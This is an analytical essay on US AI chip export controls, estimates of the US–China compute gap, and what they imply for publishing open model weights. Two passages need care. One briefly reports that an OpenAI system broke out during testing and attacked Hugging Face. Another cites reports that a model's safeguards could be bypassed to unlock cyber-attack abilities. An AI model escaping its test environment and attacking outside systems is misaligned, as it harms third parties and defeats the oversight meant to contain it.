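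Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips Horinger probably contains. They estimated that it has about 113,000 working Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Their 90 per cent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, because the photographs don't show what is in the racks. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times the computing power of the central estimate and eight times that of the top of the range. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

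This is good evidence about what China can build from its own chips, but it compares single sites. Chinese labs also train on Nvidia chips at home and abroad, so the national ratio could be smaller.

Rhodium Group tried to include all of this in its December projections. With enforcement unchanged, the United States would have 6 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies could use. Under Rhodium's strict scenario, it would have 12 times as much. The range for 2030 is wider, from 3 to 17 times. The 2027 figure depends largely on American enforcement, but by 2030 the most important unknown is how many chips China's own factories can make.

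Rhodium's count leaves out American companies' data centres in other countries, so it may understate their advantage. The strict scenario also uses optimistic assumptions about enforcement.

Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the two companies' output. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates each country's share of the world's AI computing power in 2025. IFP, a Washington think tank, looks only at chips acquired during 2026 and asks what would happen if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a scaled-down version of its Blackwell chip.

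| Source | What it compares | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Share of world computing power, 2025 | about 5 times |
| Rhodium Group | US total against all that Chinese firms can use, 2027 | 6 to 12 times |
| Cottier and Bye | Colossus 2 against Horinger | 14 times |
| Somala and Bye | Nvidia's output against Huawei's | 25 times |
| IFP | New chips in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 31 times |
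| IFP | New chips in 2026, B30A sales allowed | under 4 times |

All of these estimates convert chips to H100 equivalents by their top speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this measure is incomplete. Huawei's chips are more useful for running models than for training them, so a cluster rated at 81,000 H100s is probably less useful for training a frontier model than 81,000 actual H100s.

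### Why a small lag and a large ratio can coexist

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as equal to the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but rates that group as dominant in chips and cloud computing. The two ratings are mostly compatible.

The formula for the lag explains part of it, because the lag grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a ratio of 6 should put China about 13 months behind. That is still too long. But better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given result, and many of these methods become public. Suppose they reduce it threefold a year and both sides can use them. The frontier then advances as though computing power were growing 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, and the lag is

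ln 6 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.66 years,

or eight months, the same as CAISI's measurement. The exact agreement is luck, since all three inputs are rough. But a lag of this size is about what one should expect from a sixfold advantage in compute, so it is not a sign that chips have stopped mattering. On the same assumptions, strict enforcement that doubled the ratio to 12 would add only about three months.

A 93-day lag is harder to explain this way, since it corresponds to a ratio of only 2. Chinese labs may be putting a larger share of their chips into training. Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, points out that people in China took up AI later, so labs there have had fewer users to serve. Distillation from American models also helps them. Some of their apparent progress is probably skill at benchmarks, as Kimi K3's cyber results suggest.

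The two numbers also measure different things, since the lag compares one model with another and the ratio covers every chip in the country, including those used to answer customers' questions. The United States could use its whole advantage in chips to run more copies of its models without raising any benchmark score.

### What did the controls themselves cause?

Judging the controls requires comparing China's AI today with what it would have been without them, which neither the lag nor the ratio does.

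The biggest complication is that American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. A Bank of America estimate put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. AI Futures Project estimated that the controls made computing about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips. Together, these figures imply that American companies were buying about 6.4 times as much computing power (4 × 1.6). In the calculation above, the higher price would account for about two months of lag and the lower spending for about six.

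Two months is probably too low, because the controls also reduce spending by preventing companies from buying the chips they want. Chinese companies have applied to buy far more Nvidia chips than they have received. But the controls don't explain the whole gap, since Chinese companies would have been poorer than Google and Microsoft anyway.

Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips have weakened the controls. Chips that DeepSeek's owner and others bought before the rules took effect kept Chinese labs going for years, though they help less as they age. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts, over five times the capacity of Horinger.

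Some of the evidence comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Many of these servers may be ordinary ones, which are legal. But servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, and few machines other than AI servers are that expensive.

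If nearly half of China's computing power comes through these routes, closing them would almost double the ratio, which matches Rhodium's rise from 6 to 12. This suggests that the controls as written would restrict training capacity about twice as much as they have in practice.

When Beijing discourages Chinese labs from buying chips that Washington has approved for sale, the resulting shortage is caused by Chinese policy, though it is easy to mistake for an effect of US export controls. Commerce had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips by May 2026, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by early November. Nvidia's later sales figures suggest that the number may have been twice that. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026) reports that shipments were stalled in June while Beijing steered its technology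 companies towards local suppliers.

The lag is also hard to interpret. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling a model from Anthropic. The Decoder thinks the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support the charge. That would make sense if American models refuse to write exploits and so provide few examples to learn from, but Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on such work. If distillation explains much of K3's performance, the short lag reflects American developers' failure to protect their models and is weak evidence about chips.

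The controls may even have done something to shorten the lag, if Brookings was right that scarcity makes Chinese labs more efficient. Fortune (2026) quoted Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," and this forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency. But the gain in efficiency probably doesn't outweigh the loss of the chips, since the same companies keep trying to buy more.

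If the controls are meant to deny China the capacity to train new models, the best evidence against them is LongCat 2.0, which has attracted much less attention than Kimi K3. The delivery company Meituan launched the model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, in June 2026 and said it had used only Chinese chips to train it. Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this would have been "inconceivable in October 2022". Washington can stop smuggling and renting with enough effort, but it can't take away chips that China makes for itself. One training run doesn't prove that Chinese labs can keep pace this way, especially when Huawei's total output is so small. If several of the leading labs did the same for their next models, the case for the controls would be much weaker.

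The controls have done poorly at keeping China from having strong models, and somewhat better at limiting the computing power behind them. American spending explains much of the second result. Smuggling and renting have undone perhaps half of what the rules would otherwise achieve.

### The Commission's argument about factories

In a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong argues that both tests are incomplete. She describes two loops in China's strategy. In the digital loop, Chinese labs publish cheap models, people around the world adopt them, and the labs use what they learn to make better ones. In the physical loop, companies put AI into factories, warehouses and robots, which produce data they can use to improve their AI.

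Luong writes that the controls "primarily target the digital loop" by restricting the chips used to train frontier models, but they do little about the physical loop. A modest model is often good enough for a factory, and as open models need less computing power to run, China can collect more factory data without the best chips. Beijing encourages this collection, for example by letting companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets. Even successful limits on training compute might therefore fail to stop China from gaining an advantage in industrial AI.

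The argument is plausible, because data about how a robot's grip slips or a weld fails isn't on the internet, and China has more factories than any other country. But it is a forecast, and Luong says only that such data "may compound into advantages". A company also still needs chips to train on the data, even if it needs fewer than Moonshot does. American companies collect physical data too, and the largest training set in Luong's comparison of 2025 models is Nvidia's, for a system that learns from video how objects move.

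Her argument is a problem for both readings. CAISI's five fields don't include running a factory, so China could take the lead in that without changing the measured lag. The compute ratio wouldn't show it either, since the United States could have 12 times as many chips and still have less experience using them on a production line.

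## What does each reading imply for releasing model weights?

People who agree on what the chip controls are for can still disagree about whether American companies should be free to publish strong models, because the answer also depends on other assumptions.

### If the aim is to deny capabilities

Someone who wants to keep particular AI capabilities out of China can't be satisfied with chip controls alone, because a published model gets around them. They can ask for limits on publication, accept the loss, or settle for a delay. The case for limits needs several premises:

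- The American model can do something that no model already in Chinese hands can do.
- China would not soon get the same ability by training, distilling or stealing a model.
- The government can enforce the limit, which would mean narrowing the exemption for published material and probably defending the change in court.
- Keeping the weights from China is worth more than what American researchers, companies and network defenders would have done with them.

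The first two premises can be put into rough numbers. Suppose China's best model is *L* months behind the frontier, and an American developer publishes a model *D* months after it was the best in existence. The release then moves China forward by

L − D months,

or not at all if *D* is larger than *L*. With the best Chinese open model about three months behind, as Raschka measured in early December 2026, an American company that waited three months before publishing would add nothing to China's general level. The wait would have to be longer in any field where China is further behind.

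The better the chip controls work, the longer the United States has to wait before releasing weights if it wants to keep its lead. With twelve times China's computing power and fivefold annual growth, it would be about 19 months ahead by the earlier formula, and releasing weights after three months would give away 16 months of that lead. Limits on publication therefore achieve little until the chip controls hold, and someone who thinks the controls have already failed has little reason to restrict American open models because of China.

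Delaying the release of weights can be enough for some purposes. If the worry is that attackers will use a model to find flaws in American software, the developer can give defenders access first and release the weights after they have fixed the flaws it found. That doesn't work for a capability with no quick fix, such as help with a biological weapon.

### If the aim is to limit training capacity

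Publishing weights doesn't give China any chips, so a government with this aim can ban chip sales without restricting publication. It still has to assume that downloaded weights won't make Chinese chips much more productive in building the next model. Unless it cares more about how many copies each side can run than about the lag, it also has to assume that American companies won't publish their leading models so often that the compute ratio stops affecting the lag.

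Free models could also shrink the ratio if they cut the profits of the leading American laboratories and those laboratories bought fewer chips as a result. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes the claim that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, arguing that it rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. American companies were still investing large sums in 2026, when strong open models were already available, which suggests that any such effect has been modest so far.

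Weights may not even be the most sensitive thing that a laboratory publishes. Suppose an American laboratory described a training method that made chips 2.5 times as productive, the gain that Moonshot attributes to its design changes in Kimi K3, and Chinese laboratories had not known about it. At fivefold growth, China's lag would shrink by

ln 2.5 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.57 years,

or about seven months. A downloaded model becomes outdated month by month, while a good method can help with every new model until someone finds a better one. On the capacity reading, a twenty-page technical report could thus do more harm than a terabyte of weights.

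### If the aim is to keep others dependent

Lutnick's argument for selling chips also applies to models. If companies around the world build on American open models, the United States stays central to the industry. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would shift the global spread of open AI towards Chinese models without slowing China. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the commerce secretary, said in June that much of the world would probably come to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least at the margin (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)).

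The premise that people who use American weights will stay with American hardware is weak. Cheung and Wang point out that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products directly to a model once its developer publishes the weights. They are writing about Chinese models, but Huawei could do the same with an American one. A hosted model creates much more dependence because the supplier can switch it off, but a cautious customer may not want it for the same reason.

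Nvidia can profit from open-weight models even if their users don't strictly depend on its chips, because every company that runs such a model needs chips and most will buy Nvidia's. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October.

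The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China worry that China is using the same strategy. In their November report, they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

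This aim can be combined with denying capabilities. An American open model that only matched the best Chinese one would give American companies an alternative while giving China almost nothing new. But customers who already use Kimi K3 would want a reason to switch, most obviously a better model.

### NTIA's advice in 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, in a report President Biden had requested in his October 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA wanted officials to collect and evaluate evidence of the risks and be ready to act if the evidence became strong enough. It judged open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology.

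Biden's officials were also considering export controls on models themselves, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, saw early signs that they would base these on computing power. The resulting control, in the January 2025 Framework, covered closed weights but exempted published models for much the same reasons that NTIA had given.

In mid-2024 the best-known open models were American, so an American restriction would have covered much of what was worth restricting. By late 2026 the strongest ones were Chinese. Open models have become far more dangerous, especially in cyber attacks, but an American release adds little danger if people already have an equally capable Chinese model. Under NTIA's standard, the case for restricting American releases can therefore weaken even as the models get more dangerous.

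Some monitoring has gone ahead. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 provide the kind of evidence NTIA wanted, but the US government can do little about a bad result when the developer is in Beijing.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Washington did restrict foreign access to closed frontier models, as reported, for 18 days. Anthropic published its account the day the order was issued, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Lutnick's later withdrawal of the order confirmed it. On 26 June he exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

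Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm cites public reporting that another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full cyber abilities, such as writing working attack code.

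This step fits the capability reading. The government was trying to stop foreigners from using something that a finished model could already do, and the order had no effect on anyone's supply of chips. (It would also have interrupted distillation, but that was not the reported reason.)

However, the order is weak evidence about policy towards China. It covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and one customer with staff in Canada sued. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, the order denied adversaries very little. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

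The order also exposed an oddity in the law, which gives the government more power over a model that its developer can withdraw in an evening than over published weights that nobody can withdraw. The military-intelligence ground applies only to items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which don't cover published software. If Anthropic had posted the weights of Fable 5 on a public website, the government could no longer have used that ground.

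In August the White House settled on a voluntary arrangement in which companies can submit closed models for review before release. The unpublished framework says that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Fear of an oligopoly is a reason to protect open models that is unrelated to what chips are used for.

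### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The release of Kimi K3 revived the idea of banning Chinese models, and American technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) says Microsoft shepherded the letter, though people often credit Nvidia because Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X. It began with 25 companies and had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Google and OpenAI held back at first but later signed, while Anthropic did not sign.

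The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They admitted that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix more problems in a model they can inspect.

At least one incident illustrates the argument about defenders well. An OpenAI system broke out during testing and attacked Hugging Face, the site where most developers share open models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium said on the Trivium China Podcast that Hugging Face first tried commercial models to investigate the attack, but their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 instead.

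The signatories did not mention China or take a position on chip exports. Both a supporter of the strictest chip controls and Huang, who wants to sell chips to China, could have signed the letter.

Amodei replied on 27 July, in the statement Anthropic published, that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His main concern is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He wrote that whether anyone publishes the models is irrelevant to this danger, and that the worst one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. His secondary concern is that someone will misuse a powerful model for cyber or biological attacks, or that the model will have serious alignment problems. Open weights can make this worse, because nobody can monitor their use or recall them. Banning American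 businesses from using them would not help, since those businesses are not the likely attackers.

He asked for three other measures: stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The chip controls address the first danger, and he claims only an indirect benefit against the second. His position is close to a pure capacity reading, with a separate policy for dangerous capabilities.

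Amodei opposes a ban on open models but accepts a testing requirement that could stop the release of individual ones. In its June statement, Anthropic had written that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. With that power, regulators could presumably stop the release of an open model if tests showed that it could help make a pandemic virus. An article in Tech Policy Press takes a similar position, calling a ban "a terrible idea" but arguing that open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risks.

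Distillation is a harder problem for Amodei, who writes that it lets China partly evade the chip bans and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If an American company released the weights of its leading model, Chinese laboratories could distill it without fraudulent accounts, and no crackdown could stop them. Tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks would not detect this risk, because a model can be safe in all three respects and still be very useful for distillation. Anyone who takes distillation as seriously as Amodei does therefore has a reason to oppose releasing the weights of the best American models, even on the capacity reading. He doesn't discuss this case, perhaps because no American company was about to release its leading model.

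### Measures against Chinese open models

The administration had considered acting against Chinese open models before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 officials discussed:

- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List
- an official warning about the threats they posed
- an order making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models
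- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four. After Kimi K3 came out, Lutnick, Bessent and the White House chief of staff debated sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the developers, according to a *New York Times* account relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The administration backed off after Silicon Valley protested, and turned to making American models more competitive.

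As of mid-October, Zhou found no ban and no new Entity List action, but Congress was working on narrower measures. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar federal agencies from using the models or software built on them. A clause in the Senate's defence bill would similarly restrict the Pentagon, and it also covers "derivative" models, including those fine-tuned or distilled from a Chinese one.

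Neither of the two main readings supports a ban on American use of Chinese open-weight models. If a bank in Ohio stops using Kimi K3, China still has the model and all of its chips. The bank may be safer from hidden flaws and from dependence on a Chinese supplier, and those risks are good reasons for an import policy. A ban could also reduce the revenue that Chinese laboratories spend on computing, but probably only slightly, because many users of open weights pay the developer nothing.

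Listing a laboratory restricts what Americans may supply to it. That can reduce its training capacity, although Zhipu has kept releasing strong models while on the list.

### Beijing's own limits

China has similar doubts about giving away its best models. Cheung and Wang describe growing support for "tiered governance", under which the rules for a model depend on how sensitive it is. At a roundtable convened in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels:

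- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would file with a regulator and could then publish it.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls.
- Core technology that affects national security would stay unpublished, or be opened only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. None of these proposals was law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. In the Commerce Ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence.

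Schaefer points out that the ministry already runs China's licensing system for rare earths. If it added models to the list, it would have to decide whether posting weights online counts as an export, an issue American law handles by exempting published material. She guesses that Beijing will compromise by letting companies offer a new model online immediately but making them wait for approval to release the weights. This would be the kind of publication delay described above, but imposed by China.

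Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is less sure that limits are coming. Open models bring Chinese companies attention and customers, and Beijing has evidently judged the risks acceptable so far. Alibaba, which had kept its strongest Qwen model closed earlier in the year, resumed publishing its top models' weights with Qwen 3.8. Webster also suggests that officials may feel safe because Chinese laboratories are behind. If a new kind of model is dangerous, the Americans will probably discover this first, and Beijing will have time to stop a release.

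If he is right, American chip controls may be helping to keep Chinese models open, since a larger lag makes publication look safer to Beijing. If China caught up, it might publish less. American officials would then find it harder to judge their own companies' releases, because the best published Chinese model would no longer reflect China's actual progress.

### Is it inconsistent to support both chip controls and open release?

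Some argue that if AI is too dangerous for China to have the chips, American companies shouldn't be allowed to give China the models. Giving up either chip controls or open models would resolve the inconsistency. Truth on the Market favors keeping open models and abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims. An essay in Lawfare likewise calls the belief that denial keeps the United States ahead a fallacy of American AI policy.

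But two policies are inconsistent only if no reasonable aim supports both. Given the assumptions above, the aim of limiting training capacity supports both, so the general charge of inconsistency fails. Supporters of that aim may be wrong about how much a download helps the next training run, but that factual mistake wouldn't make the policies inconsistent.

The charge succeeds against some individual arguments. Suppose someone opposes a sale of H200s because Chinese hackers could use them to run a model that finds flaws in American software, and also supports publishing a better model for the same task. They can reasonably reply that more chips would let the hackers run more copies, but they then concede that the controls limit the scale of the attacks, not access to the capability. The charge fails against someone who objects to the sale because the chips will help simulate nuclear explosions,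 since a language model can't substitute for the chips in that work.

In January 2025, BIS chose not to restrict open models because it judged that they were not yet dangerous enough. That decision was consistent even with an aim of denying capabilities, but only as long as the judgement remained true.

Washington's combination of policies in mid-2026 is harder to defend. By the end of May, Commerce had approved the export of 879,000 AI chips to China. Less than two weeks later, it required a licence before a Canadian could use Fable 5. The goal of denying capabilities might justify the licence requirement, but it counts against the chip exports, as does the goal of limiting training capacity. The goal of making foreigners depend on American technology could justify the chip exports, but the licence requirement works against that goal by showing them how suddenly they can lose access.
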